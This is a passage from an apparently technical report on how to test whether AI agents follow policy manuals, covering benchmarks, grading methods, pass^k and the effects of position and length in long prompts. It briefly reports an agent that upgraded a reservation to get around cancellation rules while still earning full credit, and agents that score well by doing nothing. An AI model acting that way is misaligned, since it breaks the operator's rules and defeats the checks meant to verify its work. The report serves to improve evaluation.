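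The opposite danger is that an agent passes by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately ends every conversation scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks. In these tasks the database should stay as it is and the agent doesn't have to tell the customer anything in particular, so a reasoned refusal and silence get the same grade.

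The test can require evidence for a refusal, such as looking up the order and giving the customer the correct reason. It can also pair each case the agent should refuse with a nearly identical one in which it should act. For example, if the limit is 23 days, one customer could return a kettle after 27 days and another after 22. An agent that always refuses, or always hands the case to a colleague, then fails one case in each pair.

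### MANTRA: from a manual to checked cases

Writing cases by hand is slow, especially for a long manual. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automated most of the work. Their system takes a manual and a description of the agent's tools, and works from the rules to the cases:

1. Software splits the manual into sections, and a language model adds links between sections that refer to each other.
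2. The software picks a few sections, favouring those it has used least. The model then writes cases that involve them, each with a request and the facts behind it.
3. For each case, the model writes checks on the agent's tool calls. A check can require a call, forbid one or set the order of two calls.
4. Separately, the model turns the same sections into a "world model", which specifies for each tool what must be true before the agent uses it and what changes afterwards.
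5. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the checks with the world model.
6. Where they disagree, the model judges which is wrong and repairs it. After five rounds, any case that still has a conflict goes to a human reviewer.

The comparison in step 5 runs in two directions. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the checks for a case, $W$ the world model and $P$ the statement that every tool the checks mention is used only when its preconditions hold. The forward search looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that satisfies

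$$c_1 \land \dots \land c_n \land \neg P$$

while respecting the rest of the world model. Such a sequence passes every check but breaks a precondition, which suggests that a check is missing. The backward audit takes each check $c_j$ in turn and looks for a sequence that satisfies

$$W \land \neg c_j \land \bigwedge_{k \neq j} c_k$$

This sequence obeys the world model and fails only $c_j$, so that check may be unnecessary. The two searches automate the tests for completeness and minimality.

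In one case, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The manual requires the agent to check the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor from the warehouse. The first set of checks required both calls but allowed them in either order. The solver found a sequence that assigned the person first, and the system added a check on the order.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 candidate cases and kept 285, covering six domains and manuals of up to 16,644 words. They left out the cases that needed human review and inspected the rest themselves. Conflicts that the system couldn't resolve mostly came from ambiguous passages, so the final set probably makes the manuals look clearer than they are. The same language model wrote both the checks and the world model, so it could have made the same error in both, although the researchers found no case of this. A more serious problem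 is that both come from the same few sections, so the solver can't detect an exception elsewhere in the manual that changes the outcome if the system hasn't linked it.

The researchers then ran six small and mid-sized models five times on each case and sorted the 10,895 failed checks. In 58%, the agent never made a required call. In another 18%, it never made an "anchoring" call, one that another call had to come before or after. Forbidden calls account for 20%, and calls in the wrong order for only 2%. Most of the missing calls were lookups. In one case, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 looked up the order and the items in all five runs and correctly changed nothing, whereas two smaller models tried to change the order straight away every time.

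The 76% covers more than failures in which the agent missed a rule. An agent can skip a lookup because it never noticed the clause that requires it, or because it read the clause and ignored it. A call with the wrong details also counts as missing, so some of these failures are execution errors. One early mistake can also cause several checks to fail, and if a test checks mostly for required calls, most of the failures it records will be missing calls.

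### Grading by final state or by a model judge

The main alternative to τ-bench's final-state grading is a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. Companies often use judges on real conversations, which have no answer key.

Im compared the two methods on 2,160 runs. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them but agreed with the final-state grade on only 56.2%. Two people then labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the runs. After weighting these to represent the full set, Im estimated that the final-state grade matched the human verdict 81.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the judge. The agent made a forbidden change in 11 of the labelled runs, all of which the final-state grade failed and the judge passed.

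Giving that judge the policy did not help. A much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the human labellers considered entirely correct. These are small numbers from a single benchmark, and Im was one of the two labellers. Still, the results are a good reason to test a judge on both correct runs and runs with known violations before trusting its scores.

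Final-state grading also does not check how the agent reached the result. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run in which the agent cancelled two reservations without first checking whether the customer had already flown. It also upgraded one reservation to business class to get around the cancellation rules. The run received full credit. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a standard agent made 25.4% of its changes in successful airline runs without a lookup that the policy required, compared with 47.6% in successful shop runs.

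Checks on tool calls, like those in MANTRA, fill much of this gap and give the same result every time. A sensible evaluation grades the outcome by the final state and the procedure by these checks, and uses a judge only for what neither can measure, such as whether the agent gave the customer the right reason.

### Measuring reliability with pass^k

Agents often behave differently between runs, so each case needs several runs. The usual success rate averages over these runs, whereas pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n runs succeed, pass^k is estimated as $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes.

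Suppose two agents attempt the same cases four times each. Agent A succeeds every time on half the cases and never on the others. Agent B succeeds twice on every case.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 (ordinary success rate) | 50% | 50% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 17% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 0% |

For Agent B, pass^2 is $\binom{2}{2} / \binom{4}{2} = 1/6$, or about 17%. Squaring the success rate overestimates reliability on average when there are few runs. Squaring Agent B's 50% would give 25%.

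The agents need different fixes. Agent A fails the same cases every time, so a developer can look for the clauses those cases share. Agent B can handle every case but handles none of them reliably. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, would hide this problem because it is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. B's pass@4 is 100%, although a customer gets only one attempt.

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks for every value of k, so even a steady pass^k doesn't prove that an agent consults the rules.

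## Scoring each step separately and tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose a shop's agent decides 30 out of 100 refund cases correctly. The 70 failures could be any mix of the four kinds of error, so the developer can't tell from the score what to repair. Testers can learn more by scoring each step of an answer separately. They can also do one of the steps for the agent and count how many more cases it gets right.

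### RuleArena's four measures

Zhou and colleagues built RuleArena to score the steps. It has 95 rules and 816 problems in three domains.

| Domain | Rules | Problems | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 10 | 300 | Add up a passenger's fare and checked-bag fees under American Airlines' policy |
| NBA | 54 | 216 | Decide whether basketball teams' signings and trades are allowed, and if not, name the team and transaction at fault |
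| Tax | 31 | 300 | Work out a household's income tax from US tax forms |

Each domain has three levels of difficulty. Harder problems have more bags, more teams and transactions, or more tax forms. The prompt contains all the rules, so a model can make selection errors but not search errors. Scripts calculate the correct airline and tax answers. Annotators who know the league's rules wrote the basketball cases and listed the relevant rules for each.

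For a given problem, let $G$ be the set of gold rules, $U$ the set of rules the model uses, and $C$ the rules in $U$ that it applies correctly. If $a$ is the correct answer and $\hat a$ the model's answer, the four measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|U \cap G|}{|U|}$$

$$\text{application correctness} = \frac{|C|}{|U|} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

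Recall falls when the model misses a rule that applies, and precision falls when it uses one that doesn't. Application correctness falls when the model misreads a rule or miscalculates, so this measure combines interpretation and execution errors.

In the earphones case, the gold rules are clauses 1.4, 4.1, 6.3 and 9.2. An agent that stops at clause 4.1 and refunds $80 scores zero for accuracy and 25% for recall, but 100% for both precision and application correctness, because it used one relevant rule and applied it as written. An agent that uses all four clauses but sends the $40 to the customer's card also scores zero for accuracy, but it scores 100% for both recall and precision, and 75% for application correctness.

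Zhou and colleagues also calculate recall, precision and application correctness for each rule across all the problems. A rule's recall is how often the model used it when a problem required it. These per-rule scores are more useful to someone who maintains a rulebook because they point to particular clauses. The models mostly overlooked rules that apply only sometimes, such as the fee for an oversized bag, and seldom missed those that apply to every passenger.

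### How the 2024 models failed

The table gives results for the easiest problems in each domain, with no worked example in the prompt. Llama-3.1 70B was one of the weaker models in the test, and o1-preview was the strongest.

| Domain | Model | Recall | Precision | Application correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Llama-3.1 70B | 55.8% | 100% | 76.4% | 1% |
| Airline | o1-preview | 88.8% | 100% | 96.8% | 54% |
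| NBA | Llama-3.1 70B | 42.8% | 57.9% | not measured | 40% |
| NBA | o1-preview | 50.2% | 74.2% | not measured | 44% |
| Tax | Llama-3.1 70B | 98.9% | 100% | 83.4% | 1% |
| Tax | o1-preview | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 72% |

Llama used nearly every relevant tax rule but got 1% of the answers right. In basketball, it used fewer than half of the relevant rules but got 40% right. Accuracy alone would therefore give the wrong idea of which rules it was better at finding.

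The form of the answer partly explains this. A basketball problem has only a few possible answers, so a model can be right by luck or through faulty reasoning. A tax problem requires an exact amount at the end of a long calculation. A model that applies each rule correctly 83.4% of the time would complete a 20-rule calculation correctly less than 3% of the time, if its errors were independent.

The basketball annotators listed every rule that a person should consider in a thorough review of the case, but a model can answer correctly after spotting one clear violation. A recall of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model missed half of the rules it needed. The perfect precision in the other two domains is suspicious because every model achieved it at every level. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the clarity of the rules, but they measured it by having GPT-4o transfer each answer into a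 form modelled on the correct calculation, which left little room for recording an irrelevant rule.

The paper's examples of failure match the error types used here. In an airline case, a passenger's bag is both overweight, which carries a $200 fee, and oversized, which carries a $30 fee. The policy charges only the higher fee, but the model missed that rule and charged $230, which is a selection error. In a basketball case, a team's payroll was just below the league's salary cap. The model noted this but used the signing exception for other teams instead of the similar one for teams with room under the cap. This is also a selection error, involving a distractor rule. In a tax case, the model chose the right rate but multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 incorrectly and was off by $20, which is an execution error.

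Better recall doesn't always lead to better answers. When Zhou and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, Llama-3.1 405B's recall on the hardest basketball problems rose from 29.7% to 46.1%, but its accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. The example led models to use rules they had missed, but didn't teach them when those rules apply. For instance, models never used the rule on how a team's own free agents count towards its payroll until the example was added. They then used it in 23% of the problems that needed it, but 80% of their uses were in problems that didn't. Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether misapplied rules caused the fall in accuracy, because they had no step-by-step solutions for the basketball cases.

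### Later models on the same problems

These results are now out of date, and the newer ones are hard to compare. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) selected 80 hard airline problems from RuleArena. When asked for an answer directly, o3 got 37.8% right, GPT-5.2 29.9%, GPT-5.1 28.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.2%. Two months later, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested direct answers from two of these models on the hard airline set, and GPT-5.1 got 86.3% right and GPT-5.2 got 2.5%.

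The gaps are far too large to be chance, so they probably come from differences in prompts, model settings or grading. For instance, the DAR runs set the models' reasoning effort to "none". Whatever the cause, a single accuracy figure for "GPT-5.1 on RuleArena" would mean very little.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) ran all 816 problems on four open models. Without a worked example, GPT-OSS-120B solved 38% of the airline problems, 25% of the basketball problems and 7% of the tax problems. Responses in this setting averaged fewer than 65 tokens, so the models wrote out almost none of their reasoning, whereas Zhou and colleagues had asked models to reason step by step. All three papers score the final answers, so they don't show whether newer models still leave out half of the relevant basketball rules.

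### Handing the model the right rules

The second way to locate a failure is to rerun the same cases in the gold-rule condition, where the model receives only the gold rules and doesn't have to search for them. If it still fails, the cause is probably interpretation or execution. If it now succeeds, the original failure probably had something to do with finding the rules. The bank test τ-Knowledge, for example, includes runs that give the agent the documents it needs from the start.

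This comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, because removing the other rules changes several things at once. The prompt becomes much shorter, and models can do worse with long prompts even when the additional text is harmless. The selection also shows the model which clauses are relevant. An agent that receives only four clauses about the earphones, including a definition of "opened", has a strong hint that the broken seal matters. With the full policy, it would have to identify that without the hint.

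Giving the model only the gold rules can also make a case harder. A clause may be hard to understand without its heading, such as "Opened and used goods". If the author left a necessary clause out of the gold set, the model can reach the right answer only by guessing. Testers should therefore keep the headings. They should also read the cases that a model fails with the gold rules but passes with the whole rulebook, since these often point to a mistake in the gold set.

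Two more runs help to separate the effects:

1. **Gold rules plus neutral filler.** The tester leaves the gold rules where they stand in the full rulebook and replaces everything else with text of the same length that clearly has nothing to do with the case, such as rules on staff parking.
2. **Gold rules plus distractor rules.** The tester replaces the filler with the same amount of text made up of rules that resemble the gold rules but don't govern the case.

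The drop from the run with only the gold rules to the filler run measures the effect of length. The further drop in the distractor run measures the effect of similar rules.

Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on the easiest tax problems. In one run they added tax forms filled with zeros, which made the rules for those forms irrelevant, and in another they added an equal amount of meaningless text. The irrelevant forms substantially lowered every model's accuracy, while the meaningless text made little difference. This is good evidence that length alone was not the main problem, at least for prompts of that size. It is weaker evidence that the models confused one rule with another, because the zero-filled forms also gave them more lines to work through and so more chances to make a mistake. Meaningless text is easier to ignore than ordinary prose, so this test may understate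 the effect of length in a real handbook.

In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a similar series from contracts and RuleArena's basketball problems. The first version of each case has only the relevant rules and facts. The second adds passages that look relevant but don't affect the decision, and the third places the material in longer extracts from the original documents. No version adds neutral filler, so a drop in performance from the first version to the second could come from the relevant-looking passages or from the added length. Zhao and colleagues point out that the third version changes the location and density of the relevant text as well as the length, and that the surrounding text can sometimes make a rule clearer.

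### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a tester runs an agent on 100 refund cases in four conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Cases passed | Further failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold rules only | 60 | 40 | Interpretation or execution |
| Gold rules plus filler | 52 | 8 | Length |
| Gold rules plus distractor rules | 38 | 14 | Similar rules |
| Full task | 30 | 8 | Search and everything else |

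The agent fails 70 cases in the full task, and the subtraction divides these failures into groups of 40, 8, 14 and 8. On these figures, the developer should start with the wording of the rules and the agent's calculations, because a perfect search system would fix at most eight of them.

That advice is sound for a developer who can fix only one thing, but the table doesn't show how often each error occurs. A case can contain several errors, and the subtraction counts it only once, in the first row where it fails. Of the 38 cases that the agent passes with distractors present, it fails eight (21%) in the full task. If search goes wrong equally often in the other 62 cases, about 13 of those also contain search errors, which makes 21 cases in total instead of eight. The developer would notice most of these errors only after fixing the other problems.

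The subtraction also assumes that no case gets easier as text is added. The fall from 60 to 52 could mean that eight cases changed from pass to fail, or that 14 changed from pass to fail and six from fail to pass. If adding filler had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 14 to six would occur about 12% of the time. Testers should therefore compare the conditions case by case, running each case several times in each condition.

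The order of the conditions also matters, because the 14 failures in the third row show the effect of similar rules in a prompt that is already long. In a short prompt, the same distractors might cause only five failures, and the other nine would come from the combination of length and similarity. Subtracting one condition's failures from another's can't divide those nine between the two causes. To measure the effect of similarity in a short prompt, a tester can add a run with the gold rules and just a few distractors.

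The last row counts the failures that the other rows don't explain. In the full task, the agent may have to search files, talk to a customer and call tools, and any of these can go wrong even when no rule is missing. If the whole rulebook is in the prompt, the agent doesn't search at all, so the eight failures must have another cause, such as differences between the real clauses and the tester's distractors.

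The 40 failures in the first row could still be errors of interpretation or of execution. A tester can separate the two by taking over another step, for instance by giving the model a calculator. Zhou and colleagues had models write Python code for the airline problems and took the program's output as the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the middle level rose from 16% to 33%. But its recall also rose, from 85.3% to 94.0%, so the improvement wasn't all due to better arithmetic. Writing a program seems to have made the model include rules it had previously left out.

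Nair and colleagues left the model under test only one task, which was to extract the facts of each problem, such as the weight of each bag. Claude Opus 4.7 had translated each policy into a logic program once, and a solver used that program to work out the result from the facts. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the airline problems rose from 38% to 100%. It could evidently read the facts of those cases, so its earlier failures came from choosing the rules, interpreting them or calculating. The experiment can't show which, because the translated policy and the solver replaced all three steps. On the tax problems, all four models scored 31% with the solver. Such different models are unlikely to make equal numbers of mistakes in reading the facts, so the cause is probably a gap in the logic program they shared.

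### Reading causes from transcripts

Extra runs are expensive, so many testers instead read the transcript of a failed run and name the cause. This works best for search errors. If the software logs everything the model receives, a simple program can check whether the text of clause 1.4 appeared before the agent decided.

It is harder to establish which of the visible clauses the model used. In the basketball problems, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of all 54 rules and had it mark the ones that each answer applied. This method captures only what the tested model wrote down. It therefore misses any rule that the model checked silently and found no problem with, and it gives full credit for a suitable clause that the model cited only after deciding without it.

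A tester can check whether an agent used the clause it cites by changing that clause, as with the return period in clause 4.1. If the tester cuts the credit in clause 6.3 from half the price to a quarter, an agent that cites the clause but still offers $40 for the earphones didn't get the figure from it.

Programs avoid this problem because a rule that is missing from the code can't affect the result. In one part of DeonticBench, models translate the rules and facts into a program that produces the answer when run. Dou and colleagues compared the faulty programs with correct ones for hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. The table shows the results for prompts that included worked examples.

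| Domain | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Numerical error | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Federal tax amounts | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| State housing law | 96.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |

The causes clearly depend on the domain, but the labels are broader than they sound. "Wrong rule" includes cases where the model misread who is eligible under the right statute, which is an interpretation error. Such misreadings are probably common in the housing cases, since the statutes supplied with the hard ones average only 588 tokens, so there is little to search through. "Numerical error" includes mistakes about thresholds and about which bags are free, some of which could also be misreadings. The shares also describe only the most persistent failures of three models.

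Correct answers need checking too, because the reasons for them can be wrong, as with the kettle refused under the business rule. Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 answers from six models. A language model extracted the stated reasons, and a program compared them with the rules, conditions and evidence that each decision should rest on. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent reasons. The share ranged from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

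The check requires every listed ground, so an answer fails if it gives one sufficient reason for a refusal and stops. The 40% of correct answers that failed were therefore not necessarily lucky. But telling the models to cover every condition and rule reduced that share by only about two percentage points, so the vague original instruction explains little of it. The program assigns each gap to one or more of four layers: the use of rules, the judgement of conditions, the evidence, and the way the answer combines them. Among the correct answers with gaps, 35.9% failed in at least two layers. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues say the resulting profiles locate weaknesses but don't isolate causes.

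Model judges were poor at spotting these gaps. The researchers had 18 models score correct answers for completeness and calculated how often a complete answer scored higher than an incomplete one. Guessing would give 50%. The best of the 18 reached 57.3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, reached 56.0%. Judges apparently tend to accept an explanation when the outcome is right.

Labels for broken rules have similar problems. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that pays users when an agent breaks a promised rule. Testing the scheme required knowing which runs contained violations, so three models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, labelled every run by majority vote, and two people checked a sample of 30 runs from each of two benchmarks.

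On τ³-bench, the models' majority agreed with the people on 27 of the 30 runs. But the models had found violations in 84% of all runs there, so a judge that always answered "violation" would also have agreed with the people most of the time. On ClawsBench, a test of office tasks in which violations were rare, the majority agreed with the people on 24 of 30 runs, but the models caught only one of the five violations the people had found.

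Even when the models agreed that an agent had broken the policy, they didn't always agree on which rule it had broken. Hua and colleagues kept the rules that at least two of the three models had named. They then compared these labels with the results of a program that checks the recorded tool calls against formal versions of the rules. In 44 of the 49 τ³-bench runs that the program had flagged, at least one of the rules it identified as broken was also among the models' labels. This is a lenient standard, because a run can break several rules and only one has to match.

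One disagreement came from a ClawsBench rule that requires an agent to stop and change its approach after more than three identical calls. An agent had reread a document several times while making one edit to it. The program and the two people counted this as a violation. The three models did not, perhaps because the rule is meant for agents stuck in a loop. The models found the rule's text easily, but its scope is open to argument. A tester who recorded only "violation" or "no violation" would have mistaken this dispute about interpretation for a labelling error.

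## Putting the whole rulebook in the prompt: effects of position and length

Putting the entire rulebook in the prompt prevents search errors but not selection errors, which may depend on a clause's position and on how much other text surrounds it. The effects of position and length are easy to confuse because a longer rulebook also has more text in the middle.

### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran the best-known experiment on position. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. For each question, they gave the model the passage with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 other passages of up to 100 tokens. The others were the closest matches a search system found that didn't contain the answer. The researchers then changed the position of the passage with the answer in the list. A model that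 used every part of its prompt equally well would score the same at every position.

The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, by the position of the one with the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
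| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher when the answer was at the start or end of its prompt than when it was in the middle. With no passages, it got 56.1% right from memory, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. With only the passage containing the answer, it got 88.3% right, so adding the other 19 passages lowered its score by 12.5 points even when the answer was in the best position. Claude-1.3's score varied by only about four points across positions, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

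Position still mattered when Liu and colleagues replaced the closely matched wrong passages with random ones, although every model scored higher. In another test, they removed ordinary language by giving models a long list of paired random identifiers and asking them to return the one paired with a given identifier. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models missed pairs in the middle of lists of 140 or 300.

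### Why the ends of a prompt carry more weight

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention passes information to each token from other tokens, weighting some more than others. A causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not see it in advance. The model chooses the first word of its answer from the information that has reached the last token of the prompt.

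The mask favours early tokens because their information can reach the last token by more routes, passing through any of the tokens in between. With four tokens and two layers, there are four routes from the first token to the last but only two from the third.

A second feature, the residual connection, favours the end of the prompt. Each layer adds the result of attention to what a token already holds instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps much of its own content through every layer.

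Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, combined the two features in a simple model of an untrained transformer. Before training, attention has no reason to prefer one token to another, so token $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier token. Let $M$ be the table of these weights, $I$ the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and $\alpha$ the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. After $H$ layers, the influence of token $j$ on the last token $L$ is

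$$\left[\big((1-\alpha)I + \alpha M\big)^H\right]_{L,j}$$

For four tokens and two layers, the formula gives these shares:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only ($\alpha = 1$) | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| With residual connections ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Attention alone favours the beginning of the text, and residual connections increase the influence of the end, producing a U-shaped curve. Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, on texts of 2,048 tokens. The predicted ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured ranking. In the trained version of the model, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, compared with about 100 times before training. Chowdhury calls the effect "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers",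 meaning transformers that write one token at a time.

In this theory, the bonus at the end goes only to the last token, which usually belongs to the question rather than the last passage or clause, so something else must extend the bonus to earlier text. Chowdhury found that training spreads it over roughly the last 10 to 15% of the text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of position encoding, the way a transformer represents the order of its tokens. Encodings that give nearby tokens more weight increase the influence of recent text.

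Herasimchyk and colleagues used the mask, the residual connections and the encoding to predict how much each position influences trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions differed from the measured influence by 0.09 on average. The predictions of an older theory, which leaves out residual connections and gives the first token nearly all the influence, differed by 0.62.

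Training data can also teach a model to prefer certain positions. Search systems list the best matches first, so the wrong passages that look most like an answer tend to appear near the top. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a model trained on such lists should learn to give less weight to promising passages near the top. To test this, they trained copies of a small model, Vicuna-7B, on the same questions and answers and changed only the order of the passages. Training on search order shifted the model's preference towards the end of the prompt, and reversing that order shifted it back. Always placing the answer late produced the strongest preference.

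### Position effects in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test on recent models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's results at its best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
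| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in the original test was 22 points. The smallest of the new models still had a clear preference. Most models varied more in other languages than in English, although GPT-5.2 varied least in Arabic.

The models in the table answered without reasoning at length. Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models that reasoned at length first, and describe such models as nearly immune to position effects. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 38% of them and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Both problems are common in rulebooks, so reasoning may help there too, but the two models tested come from one developer and the results may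 not hold for other models.

The theory papers and these results are compatible because they measure different things. The theory papers describe a token's influence, meaning how much the output would change if the token changed slightly. Neither paper shows how much a model's initial bias against the middle reduces accuracy, and Chowdhury expressly allows that training could overcome it.

Ma and colleagues give a simple formula for when that happens. Some parts of a model specialise in finding the relevant passage, and the evidence they register for passage $d$ is roughly

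$$\ell_d = \beta c_d + u(s_d)$$

where $c_d$ measures how well the content fits the question, $\beta$ is the weight the model gives to content, and $u(s_d)$ is a bonus or penalty for the passage's position. Suppose the middle carries a penalty of 2 points. If the right passage leads its rivals by 6 points on content, it wins anywhere in the prompt, and the test shows a flat line. If a rival is almost as good and the lead is only 1 point, the right passage loses when it is in the middle and the rival isn't. The penalty is the same in both cases, but only the second reveals it.

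For the new results, Li and colleagues drew the wrong documents at random from the dataset, and such documents are usually easy to tell from the right one. In the invented refund policy, however, clauses 4.1 and 5.1 differ only in the type of customer and the number of days. The 2.1-point gap on random documents therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 would do if clause 5.1 opened the rulebook and clause 4.1 were on page 50.

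A 100-page rulebook differs from a 20-document test in other ways. It has 40,000 to 50,000 tokens, while the 20 passages in the original test had about 2,950, or six or seven pages. Each test question could be answered from one passage, but the earphones case depends on four clauses in different sections. The test questions also indicated what to look for, whereas a customer requesting a refund doesn't ask whether section 6 prevails over section 4.

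An agent's prompt usually starts with the rulebook, followed by the conversation and the results of tool calls. When the customer writes the first message, the rulebook's last clause is close to the end of the prompt, but after tool calls add 50,000 tokens of order records, it is in the middle. A test that asks one question right after the rulebook can't measure the effect of this shift.

### Longer text, even with the right passage in view

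*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies length on its own. The researchers took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and simple addition, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. Separately, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find them.

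At the full prompt length, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The model could find the text but used it less well. In this report's terms, such a failure would look like an interpretation or execution error, even though prompt length caused it.

The researchers then removed possible distractions. Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it, and neither did moving the facts next to the question. Even when they blocked all attention to the filler, so that it only added distance between the facts and the question, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers fell from 97% to 47%. One plausible reason is that models see few training examples in which related text is so far apart.

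Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points in mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 points in mathematics. The Claude results are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for addition and programming. This roughly matches the tax experiment in RuleArena, where meaningless text made little difference to large models but irrelevant tax forms made a substantial difference. For a capable model with a rulebook of moderate length, similar rules are probably a bigger problem than the number of tokens.

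That comparison used filler that nobody could mistake for an answer. Many long-text tests are also easy because they hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask a question that repeats some of its words, so a model can find it by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a test without this shortcut. For example, the needle might be that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question might be which character cannot eat brandade. To connect the two, a model has to know that brandade contains fish.

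At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. As it became harder to connect the question to the passage that answered it, the length of the text affected scores more than the passage's position did.

Rulebooks contain many such connections. A customer who writes "I only took them out of the box to see the colour" uses none of the words in clause 1.4, which defines "opened" by a broken manufacturer's seal. Clause 9.2 contains only section numbers. An agent can find clause 6.3 by searching for "earphones", but it has to understand the case to see why it also needs clauses 1.4 and 9.2.

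Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended these tests to a million characters, or at least 200,000 tokens. That is about the size of the bank's knowledge base in τ-Knowledge, which Shi and colleagues also tried putting in the prompt in full. Each model had to give the answer and the numbers of the lines supporting it. In one version, the answer depended on two facts. With only 10,000 characters of text, all the leading models they tested got the answer and both lines right at least 98% of the time, so the questions themselves were easy.

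Requiring models to cite the supporting lines exposed errors that the answers alone did not show. When two sentences supported the answer, models sometimes cited only one, much as an agent might cite clause 6.3 without the definition it relies on. The gap between correct answers and correctly supported answers also widened when the text contradicted common knowledge, as a shop's rules do when its return period is unusual.

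The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the two companies' leading models of late 2026. Developers who use the latest models can reasonably expect better results than GPT-4o's, but they should test this on their own rulebooks.

### Attempted repairs

Attention sorting tries to reduce the effect of position by moving the relevant passage to a better place. The software measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the documents that received the most to the end, and has the model start again. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two old 7-billion-parameter models with about 28,000 tokens of text. An automated research system largely produced the paper.

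| Model | No sorting | One sort | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
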